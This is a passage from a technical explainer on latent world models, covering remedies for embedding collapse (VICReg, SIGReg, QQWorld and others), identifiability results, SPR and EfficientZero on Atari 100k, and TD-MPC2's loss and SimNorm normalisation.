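$L_{\text{var}}$ and $L_{\text{cov}}$ are VICReg's terms, computed across the batch. $L_{\text{time-var}}$ and $L_{\text{time-cov}}$ apply the same formulas across the frames of one recording. Together they discourage the encoder from giving each recording its own constant vector, which would vary across the batch but contain nothing about movement. $L_{\text{time-sim}}$ is the squared distance between consecutive embeddings, so it instead favors embeddings that change little from frame to frame. $L_{\text{IDM}}$ is the error of an inverse dynamics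 model, a small network that predicts the action from the embeddings before and after it.

The six weights are hard to set because trying every combination of five values for each would take 15,625 training runs. Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The best combination set the weights of $L_{\text{time-cov}}$ and $L_{\text{IDM}}$ to zero, so the PLDM in their comparisons used only five of the seven terms. Several of its loss terms still fluctuated during training.

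### A frozen encoder

DINO-WM, by Gaoyue Zhou and colleagues, avoids the problem by not training the encoder at all. It uses DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on more than 100 million images, and trains only the predictor:

$$L_{\text{DINO-WM}} = \lVert P(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1})\rVert^2, \qquad E \text{ fixed}$$

In the one-weight example this fixes $w$, so training can only change $p$. This is the strongest guarantee of all the remedies, because no setting of the predictor can make the targets constant. (Someone still had to keep DINOv2 from collapsing during its own training, which used an EMA target.)

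With a frozen encoder, what the embedding keeps depends on training done before anyone chose the task. This can be an advantage. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Maes and colleagues trained probes to read the gripper's rotation from the embeddings. The probes' estimates had a correlation with the true value of 0.92 for DINOv2, but only 0.21 for LeWorldModel and 0.12 for PLDM. But if the encoder drops something the task requires, the predictor can't recover it from that image. DINO-WM also has to predict a grid of patch embeddings, about 200 times as many vectors as LeWorldModel's one per image, which slows planning.

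### Predicting the action

An auxiliary target gives the encoder a second job that a constant embedding can't do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, train a small network $A$ to work out the action from the change in the embedding:

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A(z_{t+1} - z_t) - a_t\rVert^2$$

With a constant encoder, the change in the embedding is always zero, so $A$ predicts the same action every time. The best constant prediction is the average action, which leaves an error equal to the variance of the actions. The encoder has to register movement to reduce that error. The term doesn't fix the scale of the embedding, though, because $A$ can scale up small changes.

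On Push-T, the model nearly collapsed at $\lambda = 0$ and planned poorly at 0.1. It did best at 50 and worse at much larger values. Success on Push-T was 89.1% when $A$ received the difference between the two embeddings and 76.5% when it received both embeddings, as PLDM's inverse dynamics model does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, when $A$ has both embeddings, the encoder can put information about the action into $z_{t+1}$ without representing the movement itself.

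A block that the arm never touches has no effect on the action term, so that term doesn't push the encoder to represent it. The probe results partly fit this concern. On Push-T, linear probes located the agent more accurately in Delta-JEPA's embeddings than in LeWorldModel's (mean squared error 0.004 versus 0.017), but they located the block less accurately (0.189 versus 0.041). Nonlinear probes still recovered the block's position well from Delta-JEPA's embeddings, and Delta-JEPA planned better than LeWorldModel. On the cube task, Delta-JEPA's embeddings gave the more accurate object position.

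### SIGReg: comparing embeddings with a Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun proposed a term that targets the whole distribution of the embeddings. It is called SIGReg, for *sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation*, and it pushes them towards a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so SIGReg tests many one-dimensional views:

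1. Take a batch of $N$ embeddings and draw $M$ random directions $a_1, \dots, a_M$, each a vector of length 1.
2. For each direction, project every embedding onto it to get $N$ ordinary numbers, $h_n = a_m^\top z_n$.
3. Compute the Epps–Pulley statistic, which measures how far these numbers are from a standard Gaussian.
4. Average the statistic over the directions, and draw new directions at the next training step.

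The Epps–Pulley statistic dates from 1983 and uses the characteristic function, a kind of Fourier transform of a distribution:

$$\hat\varphi(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n}, \qquad T = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big|\hat\varphi(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\, w(t)\,dt$$

Each $e^{ith_n}$ is a point on the unit circle. When averaged, these points partly cancel if the $h_n$ are spread out, but not if the $h_n$ are identical. For a standard Gaussian the average is $e^{-t^2/2}$. The weight $w(t)$, also a bell curve, keeps the integral finite. The program approximates the integral by adding up the integrand at 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5.

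By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if and only if their one-dimensional projections match in every direction. Checking only the axes can miss a difference. The X distribution looks Gaussian along both axes, but half of its points project to exactly zero along a diagonal.

The full LeJEPA loss is

$$L_{\text{LeJEPA}} = (1-\lambda)L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}.$$

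It needs no stop-gradient or EMA target. Balestriero and LeCun recommend $\lambda = 0.05$ and 1,024 directions.

A batch of four embeddings shows how the term penalises collapse. For $w(t) = e^{-t^2/2}$, Yu, Hu and Xu (2026), in *QQWorld*, give a closed form:

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{N}\sum_{m,n}e^{-(h_m-h_n)^2/2} - 2\sqrt{\pi}\sum_n e^{-h_n^2/4} + \sqrt{\tfrac{2\pi}{3}}\,N$$

If the encoder maps all four images to the zero vector, every projection is 0 and the formula gives $10.03 - 14.18 + 5.79 = 1.64$ in every direction. Any other constant vector gives a higher, worse value, such as 10.6 in a direction where all four projections equal 2. Four well-spread projections, −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15, give only 0.03.

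Four embeddings are too few for a reliable test, because four samples from a Gaussian score 1.06 on average. That average stays the same for larger batches, but the penalty for collapse grows in proportion to the number of embeddings, $N$, and reaches 52 when 128 embeddings all collapse to zero.

When all the projections are exactly zero, the gradient of $T$ is also zero. But this balance is unstable, because the term pushes apart embeddings that differ even slightly. The push is weak near collapse, which may explain why *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) avoids starting with a low learning rate. The paper reports that, with a low starting rate, the prediction loss collapsed the embeddings before SIGReg took effect.

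If SIGReg reached its minimum over all directions with unlimited data, the embeddings would be Gaussian and use every dimension, which would rule out both full and partial collapse. In LeJEPA's image experiments, removing the predictor and the EMA target did not cause collapse. The training loss also became a useful guide to later classification accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85.

### What a Gaussian target costs

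Balestriero and LeCun argue for the Gaussian because nobody knows in advance what an embedding will be used for. If some directions have less variance than others, there is always some task on which a regularised linear probe is more biased than with equal variances. For two kinds of nonlinear probe, they prove under smoothness assumptions that the Gaussian minimises their measure of bias. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that this is a worst-case argument and that natural tasks have structure. The robot's designer, for example, knows that the block matters more than the clock.

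They also show that partly collapsed embeddings can pass the test. They searched for batches of 256 embeddings that used only some of their 64 dimensions but had a low SIGReg score. Every batch restricted to 48 dimensions passed at the usual 5% level, and so did 90% of those restricted to 32 dimensions.

SIGReg can miss a partial collapse because a random direction nearly always overlaps with the dimensions in use, so each one-dimensional projection looks almost Gaussian. If the embeddings use $r$ of $d$ dimensions, the variance of a projection itself varies across directions, with variance $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$. For 48 of 64 dimensions this is 0.010, while chance variation in a batch of 256 contributes about $2/256 = 0.008$. Larger batches make the collapse easier to detect, but adding directions doesn't. LeWorldModel uses SIGReg with batches of 128 and 192-dimensional embeddings. By the same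 formula, embeddings that used only about 76 of those dimensions would be hard to distinguish from ones that used all 192.

The test also has little effect on outliers. Yu and colleagues show that the pull on a far-off projection $h$ is about $\sqrt{\pi}\,h\,e^{-h^2/4}$, which peaks at $h = 1.4$ and falls to about 1% of its peak at $h = 5$. In LeWorldModel, 31.5% of embeddings exceeded a length that only 10% would exceed in a true Gaussian.

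A different problem may arise when the world is simpler than the embedding. In Two-Room, a dot moves through a door between two rooms, so two coordinates describe everything that changes. LeWorldModel did worse on this task than PLDM and DINO-WM, although it did well on harder ones. Maes and colleagues suggest that data with so little variety is hard to spread into a 192-dimensional Gaussian, which may leave the embedding less structured. *UR-JEPA* (2026) makes the same objection more generally and proposes penalties that shape the embeddings into a lower-dimensional surface.

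Two results complicate this explanation. Linear probes read the dot's position equally well from LeWorldModel's and PLDM's embeddings, with a correlation of 0.996 for both, so the position wasn't lost. Maes and colleagues conclude in their appendix that the cause may lie in the predictor or the planner. The distance the planner minimises could also be at fault, since it uses all 192 numbers, not just the two directions a probe uses. Separately, Yu and colleagues kept the 192-dimensional Gaussian target but enforced it differently, which raised success in Two-Room from 84.3% to 93.7%, and the target can't be the whole problem if a better match to it helps.

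Their method, QQWorld, sorts the $N$ projections and compares each with the matching quantile $q_n$ of a standard Gaussian:

$$L_{\text{QQ}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}(h_{(n)} - q_n)^2$$

For the batch of four, the quantiles are the well-spread values used above, so those values score 0, while four zeros score 2.85. The pull on a value is proportional to its distance from its quantile, so it doesn't fade for outliers. Average success over four tasks rose from 79.8% to 85.1%. Sorting needs enough samples, and with batches of 32 the average was 65.4%. Keeping the projections from the two previous batches for ranking raised it to 83.5%.

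Das and Chaudhari change the target distribution. The prediction loss favours short vectors for ambiguous images, whose distorted copies get different embeddings. This conflicts with a Gaussian target, in which a vector's length is independent of its direction. Their PolarReg matches the lengths and the angles separately and lets them depend on each other. They prove that embeddings that match both still use all dimensions. On ImageNet-100, PolarReg reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for SIGReg. They tested it on images and depth maps, not on robot control.

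### When the embedding recovers the world's variables

Unlike the results so far, which concern how embeddings spread, identifiability theorems concern what embeddings contain. Prediction alone determines very little about this content. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if a model predicts perfectly, applying any invertible linear map to its embeddings gives another model that predicts perfectly.

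Klindt and colleagues prove that a Gaussian target can narrow this down to a rotation or reflection. Suppose $n$ hidden variables $y$, such as positions and angles, generate each image. The theorem assumes that the variables are independent and Gaussian, and that all of them change by the same rule,

$$y' = \rho y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. It also assumes that no information about $y$ is lost in the image, and that the embedding has exactly $n$ numbers and is exactly Gaussian. Training minimises the distance between consecutive embeddings, without a predictor. The minimum is $2(1-\rho)n$, and an encoder reaches it only if $z = Qy$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

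The proof relies on nonlinear features of $y$ being less predictable than linear ones. If $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. Because the variance is fixed, minimizing the distance between consecutive embeddings maximizes their correlation, so any nonlinear distortion raises the loss.

Three theorems extend the result. If the loss is slightly above its minimum, the error in recovering $y$ is also small. Because a rotation doesn't change distances, a planner that scores plans by distance and has the right transitions finds the same plan in the embedding as in the true variables. Among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and unchanging statistics, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, taking some standard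 lemmas as given.

Robot data can easily break these assumptions. When the researchers sampled the joint angles of a simulated two-joint arm from the assumed Gaussian process, the encoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.95. On recordings of a trained controller, the overall $R^2$ never exceeded about 0.5. Those recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one matters most. One of the researchers' practical recommendations is to collect data through near-random exploration. Joint angles also wrap around, and *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to such curved spaces, where the Gaussian is no longer the only workable target.

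*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) adds that the theorem gives no reason to prefer SIGReg over VICReg or InfoNCE, which can also recover Gaussian variables almost perfectly. It notes that the proof covers only embeddings with as many numbers as the world has variables, while real embeddings usually have far more. When Klindt and colleagues made the embedding too small for eight variables, it kept some nearly intact and mostly lost the rest. They leave open which variables it keeps.

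Even where the theorem applies, it covers all variables equally, so the embedding preserves the clock as accurately as the block. Each number in the embedding may also mix the two, because the rotation is arbitrary.

| Remedy | Settings to tune | Guarantee against collapse | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Temperature, batch size | A constant encoder does no better than guessing | Any feature that tells the batch apart is enough |
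| VICReg terms | 2 weights | With zero penalties, embeddings vary in every direction | Uncorrelated entries can still be largely redundant |
| PLDM | 6 weights | Same as VICReg, if its variance and covariance terms reach zero | Hard to tune, with fluctuating losses |
| Frozen encoder | None in the loss, but the designer must choose an encoder | Training can't change the encoder | The predictor can't restore what the encoder drops |
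| Action decoding | 1 weight, number of actions to decode | A constant encoder can only guess the average action | Need not keep objects that the actions don't affect |
| SIGReg | 1 weight | Full Gaussian, given unlimited data and directions | Misses partial collapse in ordinary batches; barely pulls in outliers |
| Quantile matching (QQWorld) | 1 weight | Same as SIGReg | Poor results with small batches |
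| PolarReg | 2 step sizes, the same in all experiments | All dimensions in use if lengths and angles match | No results for robot control |

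## How do SPR and EfficientZero use latent prediction to learn from little data?

SPR and EfficientZero are agents designed to learn an Atari game from about two hours of play. They learn from rewards and use latent self-prediction as an extra training signal. Both stop the gradient at the target, and neither uses any of the remedies in the table above. Their reward losses also work against collapse, because an encoder that gives every screen the same vector makes winning and losing positions indistinguishable.

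### The Atari 100k test

The two-hour limit goes back to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), which introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns by predicting the game's images. SimPLe's designers chose 26 games that existing agents could already learn with more practice, and gave the agent about 100,000 decisions in each. Every action repeats for four frames, so this comes to roughly 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), who introduced EfficientZero in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, note that the human player who set the reference scores also had two hours of practice. DQN, a DeepMind Atari agent from the 2010s, used 200 million frames, or about 925 hours.

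Because games award points on very different scales, researchers normalise the scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human scores 1. The mean can be misleading because scores vary widely between games. In Boxing, SPR gets 35.8 points, the human 12.1 and random play 0.1, so SPR's normalised score is almost 3. In Private Eye, SPR gets 124 points and the human 69,571, which normalises to about 0.001. Papers therefore report the median alongside the mean, and newer ones also report the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all runs.

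Two hours of play contain few useful rewards. In Pong, nobody scores until the ball gets past a paddle, so the reward is zero in most frames. Agents fill the gaps with value estimates, but those come from the agent's own half-trained network and are noisy. Latent self-prediction, as with the robot arm, provides a target at every step. In EfficientZero, that target starts as a grid of 64 × 6 × 6 = 2,304 numbers. (The gain is smaller than that number suggests, because consecutive screens are nearly identical.)

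### SPR: prediction without planning

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, started from Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Rainbow estimates how much future reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. SPR, short for self-predictive representations, keeps all of this and adds a second loss. One training step works like this:

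1. Take a recorded sequence of six observations and the five actions between them. Each observation is a stack of four greyscale screens, 84 by 84 pixels each.
2. Shift each observation by up to four pixels at random, and slightly change its intensity.
3. Encode the first observation as a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 64 numbers each, $z_t = E(o_t)$.
4. Attach the first action to every position of the grid and run the predictor, a small network with two convolutional layers, to get $\hat z_{t+1}$. Feed the result back in with the next action, until there are five predictions.
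5. Encode the five later observations with a target encoder $\bar E$, which receives no gradient.
6. Turn each grid into a shorter vector with a *projection head* $g$ (for the targets, a copy $\bar g$). The predictions also pass through one extra linear layer $q$.
7. Compare each prediction with its target by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

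The loss is the negative sum over the five steps:

$$L_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\Big(q\big(g(\hat z_{t+k})\big),\; \bar g\big(\bar E(o_{t+k})\big)\Big), \qquad L = L_{\text{Rainbow}} + 2L_{\text{SPR}}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so shrinking all embeddings, the shortcut in the one-weight example, doesn't reduce this loss, although pointing them all in the same direction would. When Schwarzer and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with ordinary squared error, the mean score fell from 0.704 to 0.047, hardly better than random play. An earlier method, DeepMDP, had used squared error and needed an added reconstruction loss to prevent collapse.

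The random shifts train the encoder to ignore small changes in position. Each observation is shifted independently, so the next shift is unpredictable, and the loss is lowest when the embedding doesn't depend on it. This could hurt performance in a game where a few pixels decide whether the ball hits the paddle.

The projection head is the first layer of the network that Rainbow uses to estimate future reward, so the prediction loss trains that layer as well as the encoder, which has only about 80,000 of the agent's three to four million weights. Without the projection head and the extra layer, the mean score was 0.437, lower than that of the same Rainbow agent with no prediction loss.

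Schwarzer and colleagues tried a range of EMA rates $\alpha$ for SPR's target encoder. With image augmentation (the shifts and intensity changes), $\alpha = 0$, a plain stop-gradient, worked best. BYOL learns poorly in that setting, and they suggest that SPR avoids this problem because its reward loss discourages collapse.

SPR learns a world model only to improve its encoder. After training, the agent chooses actions using just the encoder and Rainbow's value estimates. It never uses the predictor to compare possible futures, and the paper mentions planning only as future work.

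| Variant, all with image augmentation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, no prediction loss | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| SPR, five steps ahead | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| SPR, one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| SPR, matching two altered copies of the same screen | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| SPR, gradient allowed into the target | 0.515 | 0.278 |
| Contrastive loss, five steps ahead | 0.506 | 0.172 |

Every weakened variant in this table has a slightly better mean than plain Rainbow but a worse median, so each helped in some games and hurt in others. Only the full method improves both the mean and the median. Longer rollouts helped up to about five steps. The variant that matches two copies of one screen is close to BYOL, and its low score suggests that most of SPR's benefit comes from predicting the future rather than from learning to ignore small shifts.

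The tests without augmentation give the clearest evidence for latent prediction, because nothing else helps the encoder in those tests. SPR scored a mean of 0.463 and a median of 0.307, compared with 0.240 and 0.204 for Rainbow. With augmentation, SPR outscored the human in seven of the 26 games. Training took 4.6 hours per game on one GPU, about twice as long as Rainbow. SimPLe took roughly three weeks and scored a mean of 0.443 and a median of 0.144.

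### How MuZero learns and searches

EfficientZero extends MuZero, which plans, unlike SPR, with a loss similar to SPR's. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's three networks: an encoder, a predictor that also computes the reward, and a network that computes a policy and a value from any embedding.

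Before each move, MuZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*. The tree starts with the embedding of the current screen, and each branch is an action. The search repeats three steps, 50 times per move in Atari and 800 times in board games:

1. Start at the top and follow the most promising action at each point, until the path reaches an action the search hasn't tried.
2. Run the predictor once for that action, and compute the reward, value and policy for the new embedding.
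3. Pass the result back up the path, updating the average return and the visit count of every action along it.

"Most promising" means the highest value of

$$Q(a) + 1.25\,\hat\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average return found so far through action $a$, $\hat\pi(a)$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N(a)$ counts its visits. (The factor 1.25 grows very slowly in larger searches.) Suppose that in Pong the search has tried "up" seven times, "down" twice and "stay" once. Their average returns are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula gives 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80, so the search tries "down" next, even though "up" has the best average so far.

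The search also produces the training targets. If the 50 visits end up split 30, 15 and 5, the policy network learns to give these actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The value network learns to predict

$$v_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n},$$

the next $n$ recorded rewards plus $\nu_{t+n}$, an estimate of everything after them that comes from the search. Better networks make the search more accurate, and a more accurate search provides better targets.

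This training never compares a predicted embedding with a real screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues considered that a strength because, they argued, earlier models that predict future latent states still spend most of their capacity on "potentially irrelevant detail". With 20 billion frames of experience, MuZero reached a median of about 20 times the human score on 57 Atari games. But when Ye and colleagues ran their own implementation of MuZero on Atari 100k, it had a mean of 0.562 and a median of 0.227, both worse than SPR's, even though SPR doesn't plan.

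### EfficientZero's consistency loss

Ye and colleagues blame this mainly on the lack of training signal for the predictor, which the search depends on. They therefore add latent self-prediction:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\Big(q\big(g(\hat z_{t+k})\big),\; \mathrm{sg}\big[g(E(o_{t+k}))\big]\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the stop-gradient, $g$ is a three-layer projection network, and $q$ is a further network with two layers. The design follows SimSiam, so it has no EMA target and is almost the same as SPR's loss with $\alpha = 0$. The main difference is that EfficientZero then uses the predictor to search before every move.

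EfficientZero also makes two changes to MuZero that are unrelated to predicting embeddings. The first is to predict the total reward over the next few steps, called the *value prefix*, instead of the reward at each step. This helps when the timing of a reward is hard to predict. For example, if a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, the opponent will clearly score, but it is hard to say in which frame.

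EfficientZero's other change is to use fewer rewards from older recordings in the value target, because those rewards come from an earlier and usually worse policy. A fresh search with the current networks supplies the rest of the target. A recording from 60,000 training steps ago, for example, contributes three rewards instead of five.

With all three changes, EfficientZero reached a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090, the first agent to beat the human on both measures with so little data. Ye and colleagues then removed one change at a time:

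- Without the consistency loss, the mean fell to 0.881 and the median to 0.340.
- Without the value prefix, they fell to 1.482 and 0.552.
- Without the correction for old recordings, they fell to 1.475 and 0.836.

The consistency loss accounts for the largest part of the improvement. Removing it lowered the score in 21 of the 26 games. In Pong, the agent went from winning by 20 points to losing by 1.5 on average. The agent did slightly better without the loss in four games, and its score in Freeway did not change.

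The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Breakout, where EfficientZero got 414 points and the human 30.5, contributes 0.55 of the 1.943 mean. The paper also contains two Breakout scores for the agent without the consistency loss, 237 in the main ablation and 12 in a smaller one. Using the lower score would reduce that agent's mean from 0.88 to about 0.58.

The smaller ablation, on eight games, tested whether image augmentation explained the gain, since the consistency loss also uses augmented screens. Augmentation mostly didn't explain it, because scores were similar overall without augmentation and much lower without the loss. In SPR, by contrast, augmentation raised the mean score by half.

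### What the loss changes in the embedding

MuZero is value-equivalent, so its embedding only has to yield correct rewards, values and policies. If two Pong screens differ only in the position of the opponent's paddle, and the best move and expected score are the same for both, MuZero can give them the same embedding without making its predictions less accurate.

EfficientZero's predicted embedding also has to match the embedding of the screen that follows. If the encoder registers the opponent's paddle, the predictor has to learn how that paddle moves, even when it has no effect on the score. This gives the predictor much more to learn from, but MuZero's designers didn't want to use capacity on this kind of detail. EfficientZero's results suggest the detail is worth learning when there are only two hours of data. Ye and colleagues also tested larger amounts of data and found that the matching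 loss still sped up training, though MuZero's results show that an agent with billions of frames can play very well without it.

The consistency loss doesn't measure what the encoder leaves out, but the predicted embeddings contained more information about the game when the model was trained with it. A decoder trained afterwards could roughly reconstruct future screens from these embeddings, but not from those of a model trained without the loss.

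### Where the test stands in 2025 and 2026

Latent prediction has remained part of the strongest agents in the several years since these scores were published. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) combined SPR's loss with a much larger network, more training on each recording and periodic resets of the weights. The resulting agent, BBF, matched EfficientZero's performance without planning and with far less computing power. It used half of one GPU for 10 hours, while EfficientZero needs four GPUs and about 512 processor cores for 8.5 hours. Removing SPR's loss lowered BBF's score substantially. Schwarzer and colleagues say this seems to contradict a 2022 study by Li, Shang and colleagues, which argued that self-supervised losses don't improve reinforcement learning from pixels.

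*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept EfficientZero's consistency loss and adapted its search to continuous actions such as joint movements. It beat DreamerV3, which learns by reconstruction, on 50 of 66 tasks in games and simulated control. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on EfficientZero V2 and uses the same loss.

| Agent | What its model learns to predict | Mean on Atari 100k |
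|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | Embeddings, rewards, values, policies | 1.943 |
| BBF (2023) | Embeddings, only to train the encoder | 2.247 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Images and rewards, through a compact state | 1.25 |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Images and rewards | 1.459 |
| JEDI (2026) | Embeddings and rewards | 1.450 |

The BBF score is from a comparison in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), and the DreamerV3 score is from a comparison in *NASDAQ* (2026). BBF has the highest mean in the table, but it outscores the human in only 12 of the 26 games, and its median of 0.917 is lower than EfficientZero's. *NASDAQ* also lists a mean of 0.65 for SPR, slightly below the original 0.704.

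The table alone doesn't establish that predicting embeddings beats predicting images, because EfficientZero and BBF also differ from DreamerV3 in many other ways, including tree search, network size and weight resets. JEDI and DIAMOND make a fairer comparison, because Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) built JEDI from DIAMOND's code and changed little beyond the switch from images to embeddings. Both predict by diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. DIAMOND refines an image, while JEDI refines an embedding with a twelfth as many numbers and trains its encoder through the diffusion loss.

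JEDI and DIAMOND have nearly equal mean scores, but JEDI needed 38 hours of training per game to DIAMOND's 98, and 43% less GPU memory. JEDI did better in games where DIAMOND scored close to zero and worse in many where DIAMOND did well. The comparison favours JEDI somewhat, because Lim and colleagues trained it with two batch sizes and reported the better result for each game. In a separate test on five games, JEDI scored slightly worse when its encoder was also trained through a decoder.

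*Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) also avoids reconstruction. It trains a world model with VICReg and a predictor that receives the action, and reports good scores after much shorter training. Models that reconstruct the screen remain competitive. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 114.2% of the human score for STORM, which reconstructs images, and 110.4% for its own system, which uses a single model for all the games.

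The most recent result still uses SPR's loss. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the value estimates of five BBF networks, each with its own SPR predictor. The IQM rose from 0.84 for one network to 0.96 for five, with about eight times the compute. Both figures are from a training setting that uses less compute than BBF's best. Making a single network about five times larger lowered the IQM to 0.72, so extra capacity alone didn't help.

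High scores on Atari 100k may not carry over to harder problems. Schwarzer and colleagues found that the 29 games it leaves out of the standard 55 were significantly harder for BBF, although BBF's design choices helped there too. The games in Atari 100k are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. This suits latent prediction, because the predictor doesn't have to average over several possible futures. Lim and colleagues made three of the games less predictable by repeating each action for a random number of frames, between two and six. JEDI consistently beat DreamerV3 on these versions, but that doesn't show how SPR and EfficientZero would perform, because JEDI's diffusion predictor can represent several possible futures and theirs give only one prediction for each action.

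## How does TD-MPC2 plan without reconstructing observations?

EfficientZero's tree search tries actions one at a time, which works for a joystick with at most 18 settings. A robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, roughly one per joint. In *TD-MPC2* (2023), Hansen, Su and Wang tested their agent, also called TD-MPC2, on tasks that include controlling a simulated dog, whose actions each consist of 38 numbers. Even with only five settings per number, the dog would have more than $10^{26}$ possible actions. TD-MPC2 instead samples whole action sequences, much like the planner in the block example. It scores each sequence by predicted reward, so it needs no goal photograph.

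TD-MPC2, like its predecessor TD-MPC, has no decoder. In *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) left the decoder out of TD-MPC so that the model wouldn't have to predict irrelevant details such as shading.

### Five parts and one loss

The standard TD-MPC2 has about 5.4 million weights, divided among five parts:

| Part | Output | Weights | Can a person read the output? |
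|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder $E$ | Embedding of the observation, 512 numbers | 0.17 million | No |
| Predictor $P$ ("latent dynamics") | Next embedding, given an action | 0.84 million | No |
| Reward network $R$ | Reward for one action | 0.63 million | Yes, a single number |
| Value networks $Q$ (five of them) | All future reward after an action, discounted | 3.16 million | Yes, a single number |
| Policy prior $\pi$ | A suggested action | 0.58 million | Yes, as motor commands |

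The encoder and predictor together hold less than a fifth of the weights, and the value networks hold more than half.

Training takes short recorded sequences, encodes the first observation, and rolls the predictor forward $H = 3$ steps with the recorded actions. With the standard settings, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} 0.5^k\Big[\underbrace{20\,\lVert \hat z_{t+k+1} - \mathrm{sg}[E(o_{t+k+1})]\rVert^2}_{\text{latent self-prediction}} + \underbrace{0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_{t+k}, r_{t+k})}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_{t+k}, y_{t+k})}_{\text{value}}\Big].$$

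The first term, latent self-prediction, trains the predictor to match the encoder's embedding of the next observation, with a stop-gradient on that target. TD-MPC computed the target with an exponential moving average (EMA) copy of the encoder, but TD-MPC2 uses the current encoder. The gradients of the other two terms also flow back through the rollout into the predictor and encoder, which trains the embedding to carry information about reward. The weights of 20 and 0.1 don't show how important each term is, because the terms have different scales.

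The value target $y$ is the recorded reward plus an estimate of everything after it. The training pseudocode in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for world-model research, computes it as

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \min\big(\bar Q_i(z_{t+1}, a'),\; \bar Q_j(z_{t+1}, a')\big), \qquad z_{t+1} = E(o_{t+1}),\quad a' \sim \pi(z_{t+1}),$$

where $\bar Q_i$ and $\bar Q_j$ are slowly updated copies of two value networks picked at random. Taking the lower of the two counteracts overestimates. Researchers call learning one estimate from a slightly later one *temporal-difference learning*, the "TD" in the name. The policy prior has its own loss, which trains it to pick actions with high value while keeping some randomness. That loss doesn't change the encoder or predictor.

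CE stands for cross-entropy, a loss for classification. TD-MPC2 divides a logarithmic scale into 101 bins and predicts which bin the reward or value falls into. TD-MPC used squared error, which made training unstable in tasks with large rewards, because predicting 0 for a reward of 1,000 gives a million times the loss of predicting 0 for a reward of 1.

### SimNorm

TD-MPC also left the size of its embeddings unconstrained. In some tasks its gradients exploded and learning broke down. TD-MPC2 adds *SimNorm*, short for simplicial normalisation, as the last step of both the encoder and the predictor. It splits the 512 numbers into 64 groups of eight and applies a softmax to each group:

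$$g_i = \frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{x_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 1$$

In a smaller embedding with two groups of three, for example, SimNorm would turn raw network outputs of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) into (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.91). Every entry is positive, and each group adds up to 1. If the raw numbers were 100 times larger, the result would round to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so large outputs can't produce large embeddings. The softmax also favours groups with one big entry and several small ones, without forcing the entries to be exactly 0 or 1.

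With 64 groups of eight, an embedding's length lies between 2.8 and 8, and the squared distance between two embeddings can't exceed 128. Predicted embeddings stay within these limits however long the rollout is. Hansen and colleagues call SimNorm essential to stable training. In their comparison on five tasks, TD-MPC2's gradients stayed steady while TD-MPC's sometimes exploded, though TD-MPC2 also has other changes, such as added normalisation inside its networks.

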